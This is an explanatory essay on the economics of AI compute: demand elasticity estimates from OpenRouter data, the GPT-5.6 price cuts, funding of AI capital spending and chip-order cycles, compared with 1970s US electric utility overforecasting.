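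Lisk's method also requires a figure for the size of the potential market, including the tokens that people might have bought through OpenRouter but didn't. Nobody knows that figure, so he assumed it was twice the observed use. With a multiple of 1.5, the elasticity becomes 1.10. With 2.5 it is 1.21, though the model is close to breaking down, and with 3 it breaks down, implying that people buy more when prices rise. Whether the estimate falls above or below one therefore depends on a number that can't be observed. Lisk treats the exact level as suggestive.

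The newest estimates come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which tracks the market share of each version of each model from February 2024. It compares versions of similar ability and finds an elasticity of about 0.7. If that were right, AI companies would be charging less than would maximize their profit. A company that raised its price by 10% would lose only about 7% of its sales, so it would take in more money while serving fewer tokens.

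Lisk got a similarly low number, and suggests that companies may keep prices low to attract users and tie them to their products. Zhang and colleagues note that the estimate may make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are, because expensive versions may have advantages that no benchmark captures. They estimate an elasticity of 0.87 from cases where a company changed a version's price, with a wide interval from 0.36 to 1.49. They also calculate what elasticity would explain the companies' observed profit margins, and get 1.4 to 1.9. This method assumes that companies set prices to maximize profit, so it can't test whether they do.

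| Source | Whose price changes | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | One provider's, for an open-source model | 1.11 |
| Lisk | One company's, for a tier of its models | 0.78, or 1.10 to 1.21 with other market sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | One version of a model | 0.7 from comparing versions, 0.87 from price changes, 1.4 to 1.9 from margins |

Every figure in the table describes what happens when one seller's price changes and competitors' prices don't. Zhang and colleagues explain shares of OpenRouter's tokens, and in their calculations the alternative to a paid model is mostly a free or obscure one on the same site. None of the figures measures how much total use would grow if all AI became cheaper, so even the estimates of 1.4 to 1.9 do not establish a Jevons effect for the market.

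The nearest older comparison is rented cloud computing. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, but one newer study gives averages between 0.63 and 0.94, and another gives about 0.5. Demand may have become less sensitive to price as the business matured. But the studies used different methods and covered different products, so the decline may not reflect a real change in demand.

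OpenRouter's customers are unusual as well. Many develop apps and coding tools and chose the site because it makes switching between models easy. A bank with a negotiated contract or a person with a ChatGPT subscription has no per-token price to respond to from day to day.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's price cuts came close to an experiment that economists had lacked, one that would test how demand for AI responds to price. OpenAI launched three models on July 9: GPT-5.6 Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (cheap). Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, so from then until the sale ended, OpenRouter customers paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than at launch.

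OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that average daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, compared with the period from July 8 to July 26. The elasticity is the logarithm of the rise in use divided by the logarithm of the fall in price:

Terra: log 5.6 / log (1/0.4) ≈ 1.9

Luna: log 13.8 / log (1/0.1) ≈ 1.1

So customers spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra as before and 1.4 times as much on Luna. Taken alone, these numbers would be the best evidence yet for a Jevons effect in AI.

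The baseline is a problem, though, because it covers the models' first weeks after launch, when use normally rises anyway. Sol, which launched on the same day and stayed at full price, provides a partial check. Its use rose only 1.1-fold, and subtracting that growth barely changes the two elasticities. But Sol is more expensive and has different customers, and Terra and Luna might have grown faster than Sol even without a price cut.

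A much larger problem is that much of the extra use may have come from other models. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points of share, roughly three quarters of what the two gained, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. Shares always add up to 100%, so they don't show how much of the use was new, but OpenRouter's other figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1% to 12.4%, so total tokens on the site can have grown by only about 15%.

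That is normal growth for OpenRouter. Its weekly volume rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. That averages about 20% every 19 days, which is also the time between the midpoint of the sale and the midpoint of the period before it. A 90% price cut on a popular model therefore had no visible effect on the total, although these figures are too rough to rule out a modest one.

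Use rose after the sale ended on August 14, which is another reason for caution. The prices of both models doubled, since the lower list prices stayed in place, but daily use over the next six days was 1.38 times as high as during the sale. The same formula would give an elasticity with the wrong sign, as if people bought more because the price had gone up. On X, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales," meaning very large customers. About 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the sale used them again in those six days.

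When Sol got its own 50% discount on August 17, its use jumped at once. The discounts are good evidence that developers will switch models for a lower price, but weak evidence that cheaper AI makes them use more in total.

How much extra computing OpenAI needed depends on why it could charge less. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the company attributed its cuts to more efficient serving, though it also faced pressure from cheaper Chinese models. The programmer Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI used Sol to look for computations that its software could prepare in advance or skip. OpenAI says that work on its kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, helped reduce the cost of serving by 20%. That saving could explain the cut in Terra's list price but not the one in Luna's. Even if the computing per Luna token had fallen by the full 80%, serving 13.8 times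 as many tokens would have taken 2.8 times as much compute. Some of that increase was offset because OpenAI's competitors needed less compute.

### Cheaper models or better ones

The discussion so far has treated all tokens alike, but a token from a 2026 model is a different product from one that GPT-4 produced in 2023. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Meanwhile, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly moved in 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

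The two findings are consistent because customers kept moving to better models. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 on Artificial Analysis's scale of ability in January 2025 and 0.44 at the end of the year. Demirer and his coauthors compare this to personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their abilities grew enormously (journal version, quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*). A firm that could do last year's work for a tenth of the price often keeps paying the old price to get a model that can do harder work.

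Zhang and colleagues measured the same gap over a longer period. With ability and a few other features held fixed, the price of a token fell 71% a year, while the average price paid fell 17%. Almost all of the decline came from new models. Weighted by use, the prices of models already on sale rose slightly on average, because two popular ones had started with low introductory prices. More recent prices show both patterns. Willison lists GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Luna after its cut. He also reports that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1.

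The estimated elasticity depends heavily on which of these prices goes into the demand equation. OpenRouter's volume grew about 13,700-fold between February 2024 and October 2026. If falling prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 19 using the average price paid and about 3 using the price of a fixed ability. Neither number is believable, because *A* also grew in those years as OpenRouter itself became popular, agents came into use, and models became able to do work that nobody could have bought at any price in early 2024.

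Ability also seems to matter more to buyers than price does. According to Zhang and colleagues, a lead of one standard deviation in ability multiplies a model version's market share about fifteenfold. To gain as much through price, a company would have to cut its price about fiftyfold if the elasticity is 0.7, or fourfold if it is 1.9. Some buyers care about ability more than others. In programming, the typical leading model loses half its share of use within nine weeks as customers move to newer ones, while in translation such models lose no share in their first year. Most translation is presumably good enough already, so its buyers can spend less when prices fall.

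Comparing how fast chips and tokens get cheaper gives a rough estimate of how strongly buyers must respond to falling prices for compute use to rise. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises by about a third a year. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls by 71% a year, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much each year. In logarithms, chips account for a little over a fifth of that gain. If profit margins stayed the same and software explains the rest, *f* is about 0.8, so cheaper AI increases compute use only if the elasticity for the whole market is above 0.8. The OpenRouter estimates for single sellers cluster around that value or somewhat above it, and the market's elasticity must be lower than theirs. On this short-run evidence, falling prices alone would probably have left compute use flat or reduced it, but compute use grew because *A* grew.

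### Does more efficient software raise spending on compute?

*A* can depend on efficiency, and Epoch AI based its reply to the DeepSeek skeptics on this possibility. It argued that better algorithms are likely to raise spending on AI compute, and even that spending's share of the economy, in two ways.

Its first reason concerns training and has little to do with the price of tokens. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more computing to train them. A more efficient method produces a better model from the same amount of computing, so a very large training run that was not worth its cost before may be now. DeepSeek's main innovations in V3 should work at any scale, which gives the richest laboratories a reason to build bigger models. Epoch AI contrasts these innovations with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Distillation gives more people access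 to existing abilities but does little to advance the best models, so it offers less reason to spend more on training.

The other reason is that customers replace other things, above all human labor, with AI when it gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between goods as their relative prices change. If it is above one, a fall in the price of AI increases AI's share of total spending. For a good that makes up a small share of the economy, it nearly equals the price elasticity.

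Epoch AI supports the argument with evidence from recent years. The computing needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen by roughly a factor of three each year, while spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold over the same period. Better algorithms therefore don't necessarily reduce spending, but this evidence doesn't show that they caused the rise. Spending might have grown because the first large models impressed investors, and it might have grown even faster if each advance had required more chips. Determining the effect of better algorithms would require knowing what companies would have spent without them.

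Epoch AI itself raises the strongest historical objection. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that the cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000, so an economist in 1999 would have had forty years of evidence that cheaper computing leads to more spending on it. After the dot-com crash, the share fell even though computing kept getting cheaper, and by early 2025 it was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suggests that buyers had largely satisfied their needs, since a second phone, for example, adds little for someone who can only use one at a time.

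If AI follows the same path, a method that halves the computing a chatbot needs will eventually just halve the chatbot's demand for chips. Epoch AI expects otherwise because AI may come to do most of the work people now do. Wages make up about 60% of US output, around 100 times what the country was spending on computing hardware, so AI could replace a great deal of spending. This is a forecast about what future models will be able to do, so data on today's token prices can neither support nor refute it.

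It also helps explain how the elasticity could be low from one month to the next and high over a decade. Even among OpenRouter's customers, who can change models by editing a line of code, Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual switch to a better or cheaper model takes about five and a half weeks. Reorganizing an insurance company's claims department around AI takes years. In their published paper, Demirer and his coauthors write that the applications that would turn models into usable products are still at an early stage in most industries. A price cut today can't increase AI use in products that don't exist yet, but several years of low prices may persuade someone to build them.

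Forecasters have no good estimate of the long-run elasticity of demand for AI, a problem that planners of electricity and bandwidth also faced. If the market elasticity is 0.5, a further tenfold fall in price would reduce spending on tokens by two thirds. If it is 1.5, spending would more than triple. Elasticity can also start above one and later fall below it, as the history of computers shows, so even a reliable estimate from AI's early years would not be safe to extend to 2035.

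## Who pays for AI compute, and how long can spending keep growing?

The fourth premise of the argument for ever more compute is that people's purchases of AI pay for new capacity. In 2026 they paid for only part of it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the same quarter, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI (虎嗅网, *OpenAI被困在增长里*, 2026), so the two companies' combined revenue was about $27 billion.

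This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a data center earns money for years. If the equipment lasts five years on average, $210 billion of it costs $10.5 billion a quarter to own. The four companies also use much of the equipment for their own products and rent some to other customers. But they buy more equipment every quarter, and after five years at $210 billion a quarter, the cost of owning it all would also be $210 billion a quarter.

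*What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) puts the four companies' 2026 capital expenditure at roughly $750 billion, almost all of it for AI infrastructure. Other totals differ by date and definition. The companies' own forecasts came to about $650 billion in February (Bloomberg Government, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies*, 2026) and to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an estimate near $800 billion that includes finance leases and customer prepayments.

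The four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, so a total of $725 billion would be a 77% rise, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* in Tom's Hardware. Some of the increase buys no extra compute, since Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its budget to higher component prices.

### From users to chip makers

Suppose an insurer pays Anthropic $100 to process claims. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). At that ratio, about $48 of the insurer's money goes to compute, most of which Anthropic rents from cloud companies. Suppose those companies spend $25 of that money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year (Fortune, 2026), so at the same margin it would keep about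 $14 of the $25 as profit.

Anthropic, the cloud companies and Nvidia would together report $173 of AI revenue, although the insurer paid only $100. The same double counting affects the real totals. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft Azure's rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*. Part of that money is rent from Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding it to their own revenue would count it twice.

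Cloud companies depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing and finds that OpenAI accounts for $730 billion and Anthropic for $672 billion, together 89% of the total. Oracle's share of the contracts, about $300 billion, comes entirely from OpenAI. Microsoft's share is about as large and could make up over 40% of its $677 billion order backlog. These figures count future payments at face value, including some maximum amounts that the buyer may never reach, so the 89% is not a share of today's cloud revenue.

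### Customers' money and investors' money

Anthropic's customers now cover its computing costs. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and businesses that pay by use supplied about 80% of it, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Serving those customers cost $2.4 billion, and computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion. The total of $12.1 billion is less than the revenue. (Anthropic also reported an accounting loss of $80 billion, but most of it came from revaluing convertible notes and cost no cash.)

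About four fifths of the money went into future models. Existing customers supplied the cash, but Anthropic was investing it in the expectation that later customers would pay for those models.

Anthropic's revenue is also a poor guide to how much compute its customers use. While revenue grew 14-fold, the cost of serving customers grew only 2.35-fold, so that cost fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A forecast that assumed compute for customers grows in line with revenue would have been too high by a factor of six.

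OpenAI relies much more on investors. In July it expected revenue of about $36 billion for 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. It now expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in, a shortfall 80% larger than it planned at the start of the year. If both forecasts are right, investors are covering more than half of its spending.

The cloud companies have a third source of money, which is the profit from their older businesses. Their cash flows for the third quarter, in billions of dollars, show how differently they are placed:

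| Company | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |

Alphabet's search business brought in $63.4 billion that quarter, twice as much as its cloud business, so companies that advertise on Google indirectly pay for a good deal of AI compute. Alphabet could have given that money to shareholders, so spending it on compute is also an investment in future AI customers. Alphabet has now spent more than it took in for two quarters in a row. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes some of Microsoft's rivals turning more to capital markets, where they can borrow or sell shares.

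Investors can keep paying for a while, but they eventually want to be repaid from sales. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before raising $81 billion in its November share sale, and OpenAI has about $130 billion. Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, argues that a lack of money won't derail AI.

### How much do final customers spend?

MacCarthy cites an estimate that consumers will spend about $40 billion on AI in 2026, more than triple the 2025 figure. That is about 5% of the four companies' capital expenditure. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in December.

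About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. A business can use AI for a year or two without knowing whether it pays, but if most companies still see no effect, some will presumably cut back. Companies that do see an effect may be spending enough to offset those cuts. Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each pay it over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Both trends can be real because the survey measures the share of companies that see an effect, not how much they spend.

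OpenAI's recent results show how abruptly spending can change. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew about 50% between the second and third quarters. Its annualized revenue then stayed near $50 billion for two months, about 20% below target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links this partly to a poorly received model and also describes strong competition from Anthropic and Google. Some customers may therefore have moved to a competitor, which would leave total demand for compute much the same but would still be a problem for anyone who had built a data center for OpenAI.

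### Commitments and the revenue to meet them

AI companies have committed to pay for compute years ahead, relying on customers who have committed to very little. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus put its planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade. The final version listed $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn's total, which includes more chip leases, is as high as $750 billion. In June, Anthropic's customers were under contract for only about $10.8 billion of future service, roughly a fortieth of the $441 billion, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

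The commitments are less alarming relative to Anthropic's current sales. Spread evenly, $518 billion over ten years is $52 billion a year, and third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. To keep compute at half of revenue, Anthropic would need $104 billion a year, about 1.5 times its current rate. That looks achievable given that revenue rose 14-fold in a year, but the payments may well be uneven, and a price war could reduce revenue without reducing the payments.

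OpenAI's spending plans have changed several times. In November 2025 it had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of capacity, while its revenue was about $13 billion a year, according to Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*. In February 2026 it gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase to $750 billion, and a presentation from the same month put the figure at $856 billion. Stan notes that the last figure covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion may not be a real cut either, since the earlier figure covered a longer period.

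OpenAI's commitments total about $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, December 2026). Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that is $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's current annualized revenue. OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 77% a year for four years.

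### Why chip orders swing more than AI use

Demand for new chips is derived from demand for AI, but the two don't move together. A company that already has enough chips for today's work buys more only to handle growth and to replace old ones. If *Q* is the amount of AI work, measured by the chips it needs, and a fraction *d* of the chips wears out each year, then

chips bought this year = (*Q* this year − *Q* last year) + *d* × *Q* last year.

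Purchases thus depend mainly on how much use grows. Economists call this the accelerator effect. In the table, use starts at 100 units and a fifth of the chips wear out each year:

| Year | AI use | Growth in use | Chips for growth | Replacements | Chips bought | Change in purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 100 | 20 | 120 | |
| 2 | 400 | 100% | 200 | 40 | 240 | +100% |
| 3 | 600 | 50% | 200 | 80 | 280 | +17% |
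| 4 | 720 | 20% | 120 | 120 | 240 | −14% |
| 5 | 720 | 0% | 0 | 144 | 144 | −40% |

In year 4 people use 20% more AI than the year before, yet chip makers sell 14% less. In year 5 use stops growing, and chip sales fall by 40%. Sales swing even more for the companies that build chip factories. A chip maker that could produce 280 units in year 3 has no reason to add production lines in year 4, so orders for new lines can fall to zero while AI use is at a record high.

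A shortage reduces the effect because waiting buyers take the chips that others no longer need. Long contracts reduce it for the cloud companies by moving the risk to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to pay for capacity even if their customers leave.

Investors reacted much as the table suggests when they learned in December that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Nvidia's shares fell 8% in a day and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 12%, although a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled the market. Microsoft's results show a similar pattern. Azure's growth sped up to 48% in the third quarter, but new commercial bookings were 12% lower than a year earlier. A single contract can be worth $250 billion, so one weak quarter of bookings is not a reliable sign of a slowdown.

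### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money that AI companies spend on chips comes from the chip makers. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and the planned investment became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia also offered a financial guarantee for a data center that OpenAI plans to use in Ohio, then reduced it from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The smaller guarantee supports the data center's first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia put $1.5 billion into the energy company SB Energy, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

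Critics call it circular when a chip maker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in profit, but it has received no money from anyone else. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for shares in the AI company. The sales reflect the chip maker's own confidence in its customer, so they aren't independent evidence of demand for AI.

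The deals also concentrate risk, because Nvidia would have to honor its guarantee if OpenAI's business failed, which is also when Nvidia's chip sales would be falling. Honoring it could cost nearly $120 billion, about as much as Nvidia earned in its last fiscal year. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told NBC that such deals between related companies are the unhealthy part of the AI economy and can artificially prop up valuations.

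One argument for the deals is that the chips are real, and OpenAI can earn money by charging for the models that run on them. If users pay OpenAI enough, it can pay Nvidia enough for Nvidia to recover its $10 billion with a profit. Brockman told Fortune in 2025 that with ten times the compute, OpenAI's revenue might not be ten times higher, but it would be close. Nvidia's $30 billion stake would cover 4% of OpenAI's $750 billion in commitments, so on these figures supplier financing is too small to explain most of the spending. However, the guarantee lets OpenAI and its partners borrow for a project that lenders might otherwise refuse to fund.

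### How many years of growth are left?

Spending can't outgrow the economy forever. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the time until it reaches a ceiling is

years left = ln(ceiling ÷ current spending) ÷ ln(growth factor),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from $750 billion a year, this gives:

| Ceiling on yearly spending | 1.5-fold growth | 1.9-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
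|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 3.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| $10 trillion | 6.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.8 years |
| $30 trillion | 9.1 years | 5.7 years | 4.0 years |
| $60 trillion | 10.8 years | 6.8 years | 4.8 years |

$10 trillion is about 9% of what the world economy produces in a year, and $30 trillion is roughly what the world invests each year in everything from houses to power plants. Raising the spending ceiling sixfold, from $10 trillion to $60 trillion, adds only about two years of growth if spending grows 2.5-fold each year.

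The ceiling may rise as the economy grows. If world output grows 3% a year, the four years in the middle column lengthen by about two months. If AI made the economy grow 30% a year, as some economists have considered possible, the four years would become almost seven.

Compute can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more computing power every year. At the current rate of improvement, about a third a year, spending has to grow only 1.9-fold a year for the computing power of new chips to grow 2.5-fold. At that pace, spending would reach $10 trillion in four years, and companies would be buying about 40 times as much computing power a year as they do now. If spending then stayed at that ceiling, purchases of computing power would still grow by a third a year, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

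Companies could hit a financial limit much earlier. Oracle has told investors that it expects its capital expenditure to fall in its 2029 fiscal year, when it forecasts more than $30 billion in free cash flow. But Alphabet expects its spending to rise substantially in 2027.

### Why the wage bill matters

Companies that kept buying $10 trillion of equipment a year would eventually need more than $10 trillion a year from customers, because their old equipment would be wearing out as fast as they bought new equipment. Software and advertising budgets are far too small to cover that. People who expect AI to replace labor point instead to wages and other pay, which come to nearly $60 trillion a year if they make up about half of world output.

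AI companies would not collect all of it, though. Suppose an employer pays a claims processor $60,000 a year, and AI can do the job for $6,000. If several AI companies compete for the work, the employer keeps most of the $54,000 difference. Replacing every job in the world at a tenth of the wage would bring in about $6 trillion a year, which would not support $10 trillion of capital expenditure. A company with no close competitor could charge much more, up to nearly the full wage.

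The employer may also use the savings to have more claims checked, or to start work that was too expensive before. Whether that raises AI revenue again depends on the elasticity of demand. The share of the wage bill that AI companies can earn also depends on how many jobs their models can do, so people who disagree about future AI abilities also disagree about how long spending can grow.

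## Why did electric utilities overforecast demand in the 1970s?

In 1972 American electric utilities had decades of data on demand for electricity, compared with the few years of data AI companies have on demand for compute. Electricity sales had risen every year since at least 1949. They grew about 8% a year, from 291 billion kilowatt-hours in 1950 to 1,595 billion in 1972, according to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Electricity End Use, 1949-2011*. Growth had slowed only slightly, to about 7% a year after 1960, which still doubled demand every ten years. Over the same two decades the price of electricity had fallen after adjusting for inflation.

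A large power plant could take ten years to plan and build, so a utility had to estimate in 1972 how much electricity its customers would use in 1982. Most utilities forecast demand by extending the trend line. These forecasts ignored the economy and the price of electricity, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Another decade of 7% annual growth would have taken sales to about 3,140 billion kilowatt-hours in 1982. Actual sales were 2,086 billion, so the trend line was about 50% too high.

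### What broke the trend

Electricity stopped getting cheaper. Fuel costs jumped after the oil embargo of 1973 and again in 1979. Nuclear plants due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much, after inflation, as those completed in 1971, and the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. Utilities passed these costs on to customers. Real electricity prices rose about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, or 60% in total.

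OTA illustrated the effect of prices with a simple model. Gross national product (GNP) is a measure of the economy's output, and *ε* is the long-run price elasticity of demand for electricity:

growth in electricity use = growth in GNP − *ε* × growth in electricity prices + 0.2 × growth in gas prices.

The last term accounts for customers who switch to electricity when gas gets more expensive. Most analysts put *ε* between 0.5 and 1, so a 4% annual rise in electricity prices would eventually take two to four percentage points off growth. If *ε* was 0.75 and electricity prices were falling 2% a year before 1970, falling prices added 1.5 points a year to growth and rising prices later subtracted 3. That swing of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the actual slowdown, from about 7% a year to 2.2% between 1973 and 1982. This is only a rough guide, because gas prices also rose steeply and the economy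 grew more slowly.

Growth in electricity use would have slowed somewhat even if its relationship to GNP had not changed. From 1947 to 1983, Americans used roughly 2.12 more kilowatt-hours for each extra dollar of GNP (in 1972 prices), according to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*. Because they used an average of only about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per dollar around 1950, 3% growth in GNP went with about 9% growth in electricity use. By 1983 the average had risen to 1.57, and 3% growth in GNP went with only 4% growth in electricity use. A planner who plotted electricity use against GNP could have seen that a steady relationship between the two did not mean a steady percentage growth rate. The points since the mid-1970s also fell below the trend line, which suggests that the relationship may have weakened.

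Building plants to meet the forecasts also helped make the forecasts wrong, because it raised prices and led some customers to use less power. A utility has to pay for a plant whether or not customers need its power, so lower sales spread the same fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the legacy of the 1970s overbuild. A utility with $600 million a year in fixed costs needs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them if it sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, and 4 cents if it sells 15 billion.

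### The NERC fan

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published a ten-year forecast every year from 1974. Each forecast was lower than the last, and economists called them the NERC fan because the lines fanned out when plotted on a single chart. The table compares seven of the forecasts with electricity sales before and after them. The forecasts come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), and the other figures are calculated from EIA's sales data.

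| Forecast made in | Growth over the previous ten years | Forecast growth over the next ten | Actual growth over the next ten | Error in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 6.0% a year | 5.7% a year | 2.3% a year | +38% |
| 1978 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 2.5% | +30% |
| 1979 | 5.3% | 4.7% | 2.5% | +24% |
| 1980 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 2.6% | +14% |
| 1981 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 2.6% | +9% |
| 1982 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% | +1% |
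| 1983 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% | −1% |

The errors are approximate because NERC and EIA measure demand slightly differently. Actual growth barely changed from one row to the next, so nearly all of the improvement came from utilities revising their forecasts. They took about six years to lower their forecasts to the rate at which demand would actually grow. After that, their forecasts were slightly too low.

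### Why the revisions took so long

The second column suggests that utilities took the average growth rate of the previous ten years and subtracted a little. Their forecasts were never more than a percentage point away from that average. The boom years before 1973 stayed in the average for most of the following decade. A forecaster who uses this method will always be late to notice a lasting change, even without any bias toward growth.

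The early evidence was also mixed. Sales fell 0.4% in 1974, but they grew 6.2% in 1976 and 5% in 1977. A planner writing a forecast in early 1978 could easily have seen the embargo as an interruption in growth. Utilities kept completing plants they had started before they recognized slower growth as normal.

Even forecasters who knew that price mattered couldn't tell from the early response how much customers would eventually cut their use. OTA reports that in the short run, customers cut their use by only 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% rise in price, because a family keeps a working refrigerator when its electricity bill goes up and buys a more efficient one years later. A weak response in 1976 could therefore mean that customers were not very sensitive to price and had finished adjusting, or that they were very sensitive and had hardly started. A National Academies energy study found that the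 response to the oil price rise of 1973 and 1974 fitted both explanations equally well, but that extrapolating them to 2010 gave levels of energy use that differed by a factor of almost two.

*NERC summary load forecasts* is a study, done for the industry's research institute, of the forecasts made from 1974 to 1983. It attributes the errors to an unexpectedly weak economy and to prices that either stayed high for longer than utilities expected or affected demand more than they realized. It also leaves open which of the two price explanations is right.

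Utilities also feared shortages more than surpluses. In 1977 the Federal Power Commission warned that shortages were possible by 1979 and almost certain by the mid-1980s (EPRI Journal, 1978). Official forecasts sometimes favored high growth too. In 1983, when there were surplus plants across the country, the Department of Energy called for a large amount of new capacity. *The Department of Energy's Electricity Policy Project* (1984), testimony by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the department had assumed 3% growth, although its own model's most likely figure was 2.49%. The difference raised the forecast by more than 80 gigawatts.

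NERC's forecast could not correct these errors. It was the sum of the forecasts that individual utilities submitted, according to NERC's *Electric power supply and demand, 1984-1993* (1984). Adding forecasts together cancels errors that differ between utilities but not an error they share, and nearly all of them were extending the same trend.

### Cancelled plants and a default

From 1973 to 1982, utilities increased their generating capacity by almost 50%, while sales rose only 22%. The average reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from 21% to about 37% before falling back to 33%. The margin would have risen much further if utilities had finished everything they ordered. Between 1972 and 1983 they cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, which made up about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. They had already spent almost $10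 billion in total (in 1982 dollars) at 26 of those nuclear sites. They cancelled less than half as many coal units.

Slow demand explains only part of the nuclear cancellations. Coal plants served the same customers, but utilities cancelled far fewer of them, mainly because nuclear costs had risen much more. Paying for construction had also weakened the utilities' finances. Almost 80% of them had one of the top two bond ratings at the start of the 1970s, but fewer than a quarter did by the early 1980s.

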